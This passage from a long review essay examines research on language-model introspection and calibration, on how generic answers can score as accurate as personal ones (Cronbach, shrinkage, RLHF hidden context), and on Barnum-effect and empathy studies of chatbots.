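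But the labels may also reflect what the statements mean. When Singh and colleagues used a direction in the model's internal activity that was unrelated to meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. In another version of the experiment, simple classifiers that saw only the words matched or beat the models. A related test was about conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt says, such as a prompt saying that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three labels 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

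In the other kind of experiment, devised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, researchers add a pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects an injected "thought". Some Claude models detected a fair share of the injections and gave few false alarms. The input text does not reveal the injection, so this test meets the first condition. However, a model might notice only that something is odd.

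Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Lindsey's result held for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but both models often reported an injection in the new trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on the Claude model Lindsey had used, because it was not available outside Anthropic.

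The table compares the designs.

| Study | What the model had to report | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Its behaviour in hypothetical situations | A second model trained on the first one's behaviour | The model predicted itself better |
| Naphade and colleagues | Its words, choices and prompts | Other models without that training | Models predicted themselves better on average |
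| Singh and colleagues, first experiment | Labels based on its internal activity | A classifier that saw only the input | The classifier did as well or better |
| Singh and colleagues, second experiment | Whether someone had altered its internal activity | The same model with a strange prompt | The model confused the two |

Singh and colleagues did not re-test Introspect-Bench, so the Reality Check does not refute it. But the other models in Introspect-Bench had no record of the target's past answers, so they lacked some of the public evidence. A model trained on that record might have predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. Binder and colleagues' comparison was fairer in this respect.

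Even winning a fair comparison would not meet the second condition, because a model asked to predict the first word of its answer could start to work out the answer internally and report the first word. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues' result could have a similar explanation. One of Naphade and colleagues' own experiments also fits this explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 prompts with randomly chosen words. It then became better at predicting those words when asked what its first word would be, although it had never trained on that question.

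Naphade and colleagues count any accurate belief a model has about its own behaviour as introspection, whereas Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its internal states. There is fairly good evidence for the first kind, at least when models are compared with outsiders who have no record of their behaviour, but little evidence for the second.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows why even correct reports about internal changes may mean little. The researchers altered a model's internal activity while it processed one of nine numbered sentences, without changing the words, then asked the model which sentence had been affected. At the end of its basic training, OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity got 99.1% right, so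 the information was easy to find.

The classifier also got 98.3% early in training, when the model was still guessing, and 37.2% before training. When the researchers made the change a few layers later in the trained model, the model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Reporting one obvious disturbance does not show that a model can report why it chose an answer or how reliable the answer is.

### Knowing what a teammate knows

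Asking for help in a game can also require self-knowledge. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models and ten people on a game in which two teams keep track of objects in a room. In one scenario, the player puts a stapler in a bag and leaves while others are still in the room. At the end, the player will have to name what is in the bag. Somebody may have changed the contents, so the correct move is to ask a teammate who stayed. Asking or telling loses half a point, passing loses nothing, and a correct final answer gains one point.

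In other scenarios, the teammate has to name the contents instead, and the player should tell the teammate if they missed a change. A player who always made the same move would be right half the time in each task.

People did well both at judging what a teammate knew and at judging whether they themselves might have missed something. When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, the best recent ones matched people on the first task, but none did much better than chance on the second. A group of models that were at least partly successful at judging teammates averaged 89.3% on that task and 53.2% when judging themselves.

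The payoffs make this result harder to interpret. Asking guarantees a point but gives up half of it, so a player who thinks the contents probably haven't changed can expect to score more by passing. A second experiment avoids this problem because six models only had to say who knew what. They were right 95.0% of the time about the teammate but only 61.5% of the time about themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% on the teammate and 52.5% on itself.

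When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, the models' average score on the self-knowledge task rose from 53.2% to 91.9%. So the models could choose the right move when given the list, but they had trouble working out from the story that their own information might be outdated, as Sally's is.

Written reasoning also helped, and with it several recent models did as well as people on the self-knowledge task. They tended to do better when their reasoning used "I" than when it copied the story's "you", although models that used "I" very heavily often just repeated that they knew the answer.

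This task does not require privileged access, because everything the model needs is in the story. An outside observer could work out just as well that the player may have missed a change. The game therefore tests whether a model can apply to itself the reasoning it applies to others, not whether it knows which facts it has learned. Liu and colleagues describe earlier games by Ackerman that come closer to testing the latter. In those games, models could sometimes anticipate their own answers and use that to decide what to do.

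### AwarenessBench

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people (engineers, PhD students and high-school students). Two of the test's four areas are metacognition and self-awareness. For metacognition, models have to list the facts they used to solve a problem, state their confidence in an answer, and rate statements about their own thinking. For self-awareness, they have to judge, among other things, whether they can solve a given problem and which of two texts they probably wrote.

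The best model slightly outscored people overall, but most models trailed people on metacognition and self-awareness. Even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and 50.6% on self-awareness. On social questions, which include theory of mind, the median model beat the best group of people by 26.9%. Like Ackerman's results, this suggests that models are worse at judging themselves than at judging others. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

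The gap in self-awareness between people and models is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues left two of the four parts of self-awareness out of the human comparison because those parts did not suit people. One of the two they kept was recognising one's own writing, and they set the human score for it at 100% after a pilot.

AwarenessBench's confidence score has a different weakness. It is 1 minus the calibration error, so model A and model B from the earlier example would both get full marks, even though model A cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. The question about whether a model can solve a problem is somewhat better, because the model gets credit for saying yes to problems it gets right and no to problems it gets wrong. Model A would score 80% by always saying yes, and model B would score 84% by saying no whenever its confidence was 40%.

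### Longer reasoning and training for confidence

In a study by Sha and colleagues, described in Liu and colleagues' July 2026 survey, long reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at telling which answers were right. Training small models on the written reasoning of larger ones also made the small models worse at this. All of the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the findings may not apply to other kinds of tasks.

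In ConfidenceBench, by contrast, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, and was 0.121 with high effort. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a model can improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly even if its discrimination gets worse. Ackerman's game is a different case, because written reasoning helps a model notice something in the story.

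According to the survey, when models state their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of their responses use just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 made their stated confidence more informative.

Training can also help models judge what they know. Liu and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned models to give better-calibrated confidence and to pick which of two answers was more likely to be right. The improvement carried over well to other tasks only when the models had trained on several tasks together. Another method uses reinforcement learning to reward a model partly for judging its own performance well. It made models better at predicting their performance, and its benefits carried over more widely.

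The second method was mainly meant to improve a different kind of calibration, the match between the confidence a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. Researchers can estimate that uncertainty by asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring how much its answers vary. By this standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would be right to express high confidence, even though that would mislead the user.

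The choice of reward also matters for ordinary calibration. If developers reward a model only for low calibration error, it can earn the full reward by learning its average accuracy and stating that figure as its confidence every time, as model A does. A reward based on the Brier score would favour model B, because that score also depends on which answers get higher confidence.

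## Why can a generic answer be as accurate as a personal one?

A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence can be perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't depend on the question. Similarly, someone who knows what is true of most people will often be right about a stranger. Most learner drivers want tips, most new parents are tired, and most people describe themselves as more kind than cruel.

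### Four ways to be right about someone

Psychologists encountered this problem in the 1950s, when they were studying who is good at judging other people. In a typical study, a person filled in a questionnaire about herself, and a judge filled in the same questionnaire as he thought she had. The researchers scored how closely the answers matched and treated a close match as a sign that he understood her. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954), an early version of a 1955 article, showed that this score mixes four different things.

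Suppose the hundred learner drivers rate how much they would like different kinds of reply, such as tips, comfort or a joke, and a judge predicts their ratings.

| Cronbach's component | What the judge has to get right |
|---|---|
| Elevation | How high the ratings are on average |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which kinds of reply people in general rate higher |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher ratings overall |
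| Differential accuracy | Which people like a particular reply more or less than the rest of the table would suggest |

A judge can do well on elevation and stereotype accuracy without having met any of the drivers. Cronbach describes a study in which judges estimated how many people would pass each question of an ability test. The worst judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the real figures, and the best judges' correlated 0.73. After the researchers told the judges how hard a few of the questions were, the worst reached 0.73 and the best 0.77, so much of the gap had come from not knowing how hard the questions generally were.

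Psychologists now usually separate normative from distinctive accuracy. *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) built this distinction into a general method for comparing people's answers. The normative part of a person's answers is the average answer to each question, and the distinctive part is what remains after subtracting that average. A judge's ratings can match either part, or both.

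Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson (2025), in *Who Did I Swipe On?*, studied 180 real online dating profiles. The daters rated their own personalities, and 196 judges rated them from the profiles alone. When the average dater's self-rating was one point higher on one trait than on another, the judges' ratings were 0.44 points higher on that trait. When a particular dater's self-rating was one point above the average dater's, the judges' ratings of that dater were only 0.04 points higher. The judges did detect how individuals differed from the average, but only very slightly.

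Dating profiles are a hard case, because people choose what to show. Jiwa and colleagues also warn that the normative figure is ambiguous. A judge who rates Tom as more kind than cruel may have noticed that he is kind, or may rate nearly everyone that way.

### Guessing what new mothers were thinking

Traits change slowly, but a chatbot often needs to know what someone is thinking now. Lewis, Hodges and colleagues (2012), in *Reading Between the Minds*, tested how well people can infer this, using videos of interviews with 14 women who had recently had their first child. Each woman had watched her own video and reported what she remembered thinking at particular moments. The researchers stopped the videos at some of these moments, and 161 students wrote down what they believed the woman was thinking.

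Coders compared each guess with the woman's report, and the students averaged 24.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers paired some of the guesses with the wrong thoughts, the guesses scored 20.3 against a different thought from the same woman and 16.5 against a thought from a different woman. About two thirds of the students' accuracy therefore remained when the thought came from a different woman. Lewis and colleagues concluded that most of the students' accuracy was stereotype accuracy.

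Relying on the stereotype generally helped. Other coders had rated each guess and each thought for how typical it was of new mothers. For fairly typical thoughts, the researchers' statistical model predicted a score of 34.5 for typical guesses and 18.1 for untypical ones. For less typical thoughts, the predicted scores were closer, at 24.8 and 20.9. One woman reported feeling sad, as if she had lost the person she was before the baby. A student who guessed that she was tired would have missed this, though the same guess would have suited many of the other women.

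The stereotype of new mothers is mostly harmless and contains some truth, but Lewis and colleagues expect inaccurate stereotypes to make guesses worse. People also rely less on stereotypes when they have better information. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (2021), Hodges and Kezer had 326 White American students guess the thoughts of Middle Eastern men. Guesses that used stereotypes were somewhat more accurate, but using the man's own words predicted accuracy more strongly. Lewis and colleagues also cite research on personality judgements by Biesanz, West and Millevoi, which found that the longer people had known each other, the more their accuracy came from knowing the individual rather than knowing what people are like in general.

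### A worked example with ratings

Some arithmetic shows how a predictor can score well while knowing nothing about individuals. Suppose many learner drivers answer many questions, each asking how much they would like a particular kind of reply. Each rating, measured from the overall average, is the sum of four parts:

rating = question effect + person effect + distinct response + noise

Each part's variance, the average squared distance from its mean, measures how much that part varies. Suppose the four parts are unrelated and their variances add up to 1.

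| Part | Example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Question effect | Nearly everyone likes tips more than a lecture | 0.50 |
| Person effect | Maya gives high ratings to everything | 0.10 |
| Distinct response | Maya likes jokes much more than her other ratings would suggest | 0.25 |
| Noise | Maya would answer differently tomorrow | 0.15 |

If a prediction consists only of some of these parts, its correlation with the ratings is the square root of the share of variance those parts explain. A generic prediction contains only the question effect, so its correlation is √0.50, or about 0.71. A prediction based on perfect knowledge of every person also contains the person effect and the distinct response, which raises the correlation to √0.85, or about 0.92. It stays below 1 because the noise can't be predicted.

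The generic predictor reaches a correlation of 0.71 even though it gives every driver the same rating on a given question. Its ratings therefore can't show who likes jokes more than others do. Within one question, the question effect is the same for everybody, and the remaining variance is 0.50. Perfect knowledge of each person would account for 0.35 of that, for a correlation of √(0.35/0.50), or about 0.84, while the generic predictor has no correlation with the differences between drivers.

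A generic predictor can also look good because the test is full of questions with obvious answers. If the researchers dropped those questions, the variance of the question effect might fall from 0.50 to 0.05. The generic predictor's correlation with all ratings would then fall from 0.71 to 0.30, while the correlation for a predictor with perfect knowledge would fall only from 0.92 to 0.85.

### When personal guesses lose

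Nobody knows another person perfectly, and a rough personal guess can be less accurate than making no personal guess. In the example, the personal part of a rating is the person effect plus the distinct response, which together have a variance of 0.35. The generic predictor ignores this part, so its average squared error is 0.35 plus 0.15 for noise, or 0.50.

Suppose a chatbot estimates the personal part from a few remarks. The estimate is right on average but has an error variance of 0.70. If the chatbot adds the whole estimate to its generic prediction, its squared error is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, far worse than 0.50.

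It would do better to add only a fraction of the estimate. The best fraction is the variance of the personal part divided by the total variance of the estimate:

weight = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.70) = 1/3

The squared error then has three sources, namely the two thirds of the personal part that the chatbot leaves out, the third of the estimation error that it lets in, and the noise:

(2/3)² × 0.35 + (1/3)² × 0.70 + 0.15 ≈ 0.38

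| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Generic only | 0.50 |
| Generic plus the whole personal estimate | 0.85 |
| Generic plus a third of the personal estimate | 0.38 |
| Perfect knowledge of the person | 0.15 |

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks a personal estimate towards the average. The weight grows as the evidence improves. If the chatbot averaged ten independent clues as good as the first, the error variance would fall from 0.70 to 0.07, the best weight would be about 0.83, and the squared error would be about 0.21.

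Cronbach reached the same conclusion for human judges. He advised treating people as nearly alike unless the evidence for telling them apart is good. In one of his examples, a teacher who knows that IQs have a standard deviation of 16 spreads estimates of pupils' IQs just as widely. If those estimates correlate 0.40 with the real scores, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 17.5 points. Giving every pupil the average IQ would reduce it to 16. The best approach is to keep the order of the estimates but narrow their standard deviation to 0.40 × 16 = 6.4 points, which reduces the typical error to 14.7.

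Cronbach also cites N. L. Gage's finding that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger as an individual.

Trying harder to judge a person accurately doesn't necessarily make the judgment more accurate overall. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, some participants received a one-sentence instruction to form accurate impressions. They became better at detecting what was unusual about a person (distinctive accuracy), but their impressions matched the average person less well (normative accuracy). The effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how much each kind contributes.

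A predictor that gives weak evidence the right weight does at least as well, on average, as one that ignores it. But choosing the right weight requires knowing how reliable one's impressions are, which is a form of metacognition. A chatbot that is overconfident about its reading of a user will give that reading too much weight, which is one way over-personalisation can arise.

### The 70% threshold

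A chatbot can shrink a predicted rating, but it often has to choose between two replies. Always sending tips suits seventy of the hundred drivers. Guessing what each driver wants and acting on every guess does better only if more than 70% of the guesses are right. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rates, which are the known frequencies of each outcome. They complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so nobody could tell whether most tests met this standard.

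The table shows what happens if the chatbot's guesses are equally accurate for both groups of drivers.

| Strategy | Tips seekers suited | Comfort seekers suited | Total | Share of comforted drivers who wanted comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tips | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 | – |
| Guesses 60% accurate | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 60 | 39% |
| Guesses 70% accurate | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70 | 50% |
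| Guesses 80% accurate | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 80 | 63% |

At 60% accuracy, the guesses do contain information. A driver who seems to want comfort has a 39% chance of wanting it, compared with 30% for drivers in general. But she is still more likely to want tips, so the guess doesn't change the best reply, and the chatbot should still send her tips.

The chatbot can also send tips by default and offer comfort only when the evidence for it is strong. It then makes very few personal judgements, and those are the ones most likely to be right. Suppose ten drivers write that they cannot face another test, and eight of them want comfort. If the chatbot comforts those ten and sends everyone else tips, eight of the ten and 68 of the other ninety get what they want, or 76 people in all.

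Every mistake counts equally in all these totals. If sending tips to someone who needs comfort did three times as much harm as comforting someone who wants tips, always sending tips would cause 30 × 3 = 90 units of harm, and always comforting would cause 70. Comfort would then be the best generic reply, even though most people want tips.

### Why training favours generic answers

Training a model to make good predictions also pushes it towards a generic answer when its input doesn't reveal how people differ. Which generic answer it learns depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose five drivers send identical messages but want 0, 0, 2, 4 and 9 tips. With squared error, the best single guess is the mean, 3, although no driver wants three tips. With absolute error, it is the median, 2. If only exact matches count, it is the mode, 0. Under all three measures, the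 model can't reduce its error further by treating the drivers differently, because their messages are identical.

RLHF has the same problem. Developers usually collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each reply a score, which then guides the chatbot's training. The standard formula for the probability that someone prefers reply a to reply b is

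P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u(a) and u(b) are the two scores. If 70% of raters prefer tips to comfort, the model fits this by scoring tips about 0.85 higher. It would learn the same difference from a single rater who wavered and chose tips 70% of the time. The formula therefore treats a lasting disagreement between people as if it were noise in one person's choices.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from such a reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other replies.

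In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college. The chatbot asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for their studies. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This makes its answers slightly better for most students, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

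The learner drivers show why this happens. Suppose each driver could score the two replies from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Score from the 70 tips seekers | Score from the 30 comfort seekers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 6 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Comfort | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |

Comfort has the higher average score because the thirty drivers who prefer it care much more about the difference than the others do. But tips win 70% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on comparisons scores tips higher. A model fitted to the scores by least squares would learn the averages and score comfort higher. Either answer is generic, because every driver gets the same reply.

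With more than two replies, the Borda count doesn't always favour the one the majority prefers. Suppose raters also compare a joke and a lecture. The seventy rank tips first, then comfort, the joke and the lecture. The thirty rank comfort first, then the joke, the lecture and tips. Tips still win 70% of their comparisons. Comfort wins 30% against tips and 100% against the other two, an average of about 77%. The reward model would now score comfort higher than tips, although no rater has changed their mind about either.

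Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that the result is less worrying under some conditions. If hidden differences affect every reply in the same random way, a reward model normally ranks replies in the same order as their average scores. But no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, because a comparison does not record how strongly someone prefers the winner. The average score is also not always the better guide. It gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

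They propose having the reward model learn a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness data, and 77% with only the harmlessness data. With both sets together, the figure fell to 53%, although nobody had told the model that the raters had used two standards. The method can therefore show developers that a reply divides people, but not which side a particular user is on.

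A reward model takes the conversation as input, so this argument applies only to differences that the conversation leaves out. If many drivers mention a test on Friday and raters prefer replies that take account of it, training can teach the chatbot to use that detail. The chatbot still cannot learn this way to tell apart two users who have written the same thing.

### The right to be an exception

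People may object to a generic answer even if it is the most accurate one available. Cen and Raghavan (2022) make this objection in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, about decisions such as whom to interview for a job or release on bail. Every rule based on data has exceptions, and they argue that people have a right to be one. A rule's high success rate does not establish that it suits the particular person it will affect.

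Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, extend the argument to language models. They argue that how a decision-maker arrives at an answer matters, as well as whether the answer is right. A lender that picks between yes and no at random may approve a borrower whose unusual circumstances justify the loan. But it has not respected her right to be an exception, because her circumstances had no effect on the decision. By the same standard, a chatbot that always sends tips has not based its answer on any of the seventy people whom tips suit.

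Kidder and colleagues accept that a language model can respond to an individual's explanation. They asked GPT-4 about a job candidate whom an employer had rejected because of a career gap he had spent caring for a dying parent. GPT-4 leaned towards reconsidering him. They still think something is missing, because a model matches the candidate to patterns in other people's cases, while a human judge can imagine the situation from his point of view. They think that effort shows a respect that accuracy can't replace.

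Kidder and colleagues probably draw too sharp a contrast between models and human judges. The students who watched the new mothers could all try to imagine the women's point of view, yet most of their accuracy came from knowing what new mothers are like. Kidder and colleagues acknowledge that empathy is unreliable and can make people too ready to excuse someone. They did not test whether models can do more than match patterns, and the experiments on outdated beliefs suggest that at least some models keep track of what a particular character has seen. Their point about respect doesn't depend on this contrast, because a person may want somebody to try to understand them even if it doesn't improve the decision.

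The main reply to the objection is that a generic answer may be the best use of limited evidence. Cronbach thought that a teacher who knows little about how pupils differ should probably teach them all in a way that suits the typical pupil, because drastic changes based on poor information may do harm. A chatbot that infers from "I failed my driving test for the third time" that the writer is fragile has replaced a good guess about most people with a poor guess about her, and so has not treated her as an individual. Kidder and colleagues themselves say that respecting the right does not mean always making an exception.

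But this reply covers only the total number of mistakes, not who is affected by them. Always sending tips suits 70 drivers, and so does acting on guesses that are 70% accurate. The first approach fails all 30 comfort seekers, while the second fails 9 of them and 21 of the tips seekers. If the same people are unusual in many ways, generic answers will fail them repeatedly, much as the college chatbot keeps failing poorer students. Someone who cares about this could reasonably accept slightly lower overall accuracy to spread the mistakes more evenly, especially when a wrong answer does serious harm.

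Often the chatbot can avoid the choice by asking the driver whether she wants tips or just wants to talk. Answering takes her a few seconds and usually gives the chatbot better evidence than anything it could infer from one sentence. If she says she just wants to talk and the chatbot sends tips anyway, the mistake is no longer due to a lack of evidence.

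## Why do generic answers feel like understanding?

A generic reply can suit the learner driver because she is like most people who fail a driving test. It can also make her feel that the chatbot understands her in particular, largely because she connects general statements to events in her own life and can't see what the chatbot would have told somebody else.

### One personality sketch for a whole class

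In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described an experiment on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. The students filled in a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and he promised each a personality sketch based on the answers. A week later, each student received a typed page with their name on it. Every page had the same thirteen statements, most from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

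The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch described them and how well the questionnaire revealed personality.

| Rating | Students who gave it to the sketch | Students who gave it to the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 18 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Students rated the sketch about 4.3 on average and marked an average of 10.2 of its 13 statements as true. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be self-critical. The student who liked the sketch least accepted only five statements and gave it a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Everyone raised a hand, and the class burst out laughing.

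The sketch had normative accuracy but could not have had any distinctive accuracy. Forer attributed this to people mostly sharing the same traits and differing in how strong each one is. Nearly everyone is self-critical at times, so the statement was true of nearly every student but didn't distinguish the more self-critical students from the less self-critical ones. A student would have had to consider how well the sketch described their classmates to notice this. Forer used "personal validation" to mean treating a client's agreement as evidence that a test works, and he considered such agreement useless when the statements would fit anyone.

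The Barnum effect is still easy to reproduce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, a 2024 study of 2,269 psychology students, 85% rated the effectiveness of a fake online test above neutral, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work.

### What strengthens the effect

Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the first few decades of research. In most studies, people rated a personality sketch as more accurate when told it was specifically for them than when told it was true of people in general. They also accepted flattering sketches more readily than unflattering ones, though this may be because flattering statements are true of more people. It made little difference whether the sketch seemed to come from a computer or a person.

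Flattery has a similar effect when the source is AI. In experiments with made-up AI predictions about users, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that positive predictions seemed more valid, personal and useful than negative ones.

Dickson and Kelly do not think people who accept such sketches are gullible. Many of the statements do fit, and readers have no other sketch to compare them with. Readers can also recognise that a sketch is generic when researchers ask about more than its accuracy. In a 1977 study by Greene, students rated a generic sketch as accurate but, when asked, did not think it described them as a unique person. In a later study by Harris and Greene, students found generic sketches more accurate but less individual than feedback based on their real test results. A chatbot user who calls a reply accurate may therefore also say, if asked, that it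 would have suited other people equally well.

### Cold reading and chatbots

Psychics use the Barnum effect in cold reading, a technique for seeming to know a stranger's secrets. *The LLMentalist Effect* (Bjarnason, 2023) describes how it works. Most of the audience is already open to believing in psychics. The psychic notes their ages and backgrounds, then says something that sounds specific but is likely to be true of somebody in a particular group. For example, she might tell a row of people in their sixties that one of them has lost a father. When someone reacts, she confidently asks that person a series of questions, each a likely guess based on the earlier answers, and the person remembers how much she seemed to know.

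Bjarnason argues that chatbots reproduce this trick by accident. Their replies are "statistically generic", and the user supplies what makes them seem personal. He sees no mechanism by which a language model could reason, so he believes that chatbots' apparent intelligence is an illusion in the user's mind rather than a new kind of mind that the technology industry has created by accident.

Later results contradict that conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine open conjectures in geometric analysis, and a computer checked the proofs. A generic statement can't pass a proof checker, even if it would persuade a reader who wants to believe it. Bjarnason's two explanations also leave out the possibility that a model can solve problems while its users overestimate how well it knows them.

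His argument is stronger when applied to the feeling of being understood. No proof checker can test "It sounds as though you've been carrying a lot lately", and the only person who can judge it will probably think of something that fits. But the comparison with a psychic has limits even here. In the study by Ruan and colleagues, GPT-5 corrected the cook's particular mistake by telling him that his sesame paste was a dipping sauce. Even a psychic who asks ten questions and remembers the answers has learned something real about the person, though she lies about how she learned it. A chatbot's tenth reply may likewise draw on a lot of information about the user, even if its first was generic.

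### A template for empathy

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, examined what models write to people in distress. They identified ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person wrote, validating their feelings, giving advice and asking questions. In their first study, three models and 27 people with psychology backgrounds replied to 101 Reddit posts. Other people rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers averaged 3.71.

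One template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. The models that used it first paraphrased and validated what the person had said, often after a phrase such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", and then gave advice and information, with more reassurance in between. A reply to the learner driver might say that failing a third time must be really frustrating, that anyone would feel discouraged, and that a few lessons on her weak points could help.

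Because the researchers had fitted the template to these replies, they tested it again on 1,000 new posts. It matched 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models, but only 6% of the most popular human comments. Part of this gap comes from people sharing their own experiences, which chatbots can't honestly do. About 68% of the human comments included something about the writer's own life, and a comment that begins with a personal story cannot match the template.

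Replies that follow a fixed form aren't necessarily generic. Two replies can both begin with a paraphrase and still pick out different details, and Gueorguieva and colleagues stress that the models' replies do refer to what each person wrote. The lack of questions is more revealing. In the first study, between 1% and 11% of replies contained one, depending on the model. The prompt asked for a single short reply, which may have discouraged questions, but without a question there is no way to find out whether the driver wants tips or comfort.

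### Expressing understanding without having it

People can get better at expressing empathy without learning more about any particular person. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), 968 people comforted a language model playing someone with a problem, such as losing a job. The researchers sorted the messages into 128 common themes, such as naming an emotion. About 22% of the messages went against guidance on empathy, for example by giving unsolicited advice.

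How empathetic people thought they were was unrelated to how well they expressed empathy. But after brief feedback from an AI coach, 22% of participants clearly improved, compared with 3% of those who received no feedback. The coach taught participants to ask more questions, acknowledge feelings and give less advice. Asking more questions could also help them learn what someone feels, but the scores measured only what they wrote.

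Models can recognise these patterns as well as produce them. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* describes a study in which three models, three experts and hundreds of non-experts evaluated 200 text conversations about personal problems. The models' judgements were nearly as good as the experts' and much better than the non-experts'. One question was whether a reply attempts to explore the other person's feelings. A judge can answer that by recognising the attempt, without knowing what the person really felt. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, describes empathy in this work as a communication style.

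Suppose a chatbot tells the driver that it understands how disappointed she must be, but she is relieved, because she never wanted to drive and took lessons only to please her father. A stranger who read the exchange would probably rate the reply as highly empathic, since most people in her place would be disappointed. The rating would measure how well the reply expresses understanding. To measure whether the chatbot inferred the right feeling, researchers would need her own account of it, as Lewis and colleagues had from the new mothers.

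Her rating of the reply would be better evidence than a stranger's, because she would notice if it got her feelings wrong. But even if the reply fit, her rating would not show that the chatbot had inferred anything about her in particular. One way to check would be to show her a reply written for another driver who had sent a similar message. If she felt just as well understood, the feeling would not depend on anything that set her apart from that driver.

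### Advice that seems tailored

Studies of advice have the same difficulty. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared popular human comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters had experience giving advice, for example as teachers or fitness coaches, and did not know where each reply came from. They ranked both models above the top-voted comments, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o was rated better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, which is pleasing the user at the expense of objective guidance.

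For one item, raters judged whether the reply was tailored to the recipient's "unique situation or needs". A rater can see whether a reply mentions the recipient's night shifts, but not whether the plan would suit that person better than another plan. Raters also had to predict long-term benefit, since nobody followed the people who had asked for advice. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 advice seekers for five days and found that those with personalised models differed in their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

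### A chatbot scored as a therapist

A therapy session gives a rater more evidence, because the client's later messages can show whether the therapist has understood the problem. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session each of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

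Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that trained graduate students scored transcripts of 30-minute chatbot sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use for human therapists. A score of 40 out of 66 counts as competent. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions and averaged 38.1 after adjustment, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. When Herbener and colleagues included only the six best-conducted of those studies, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

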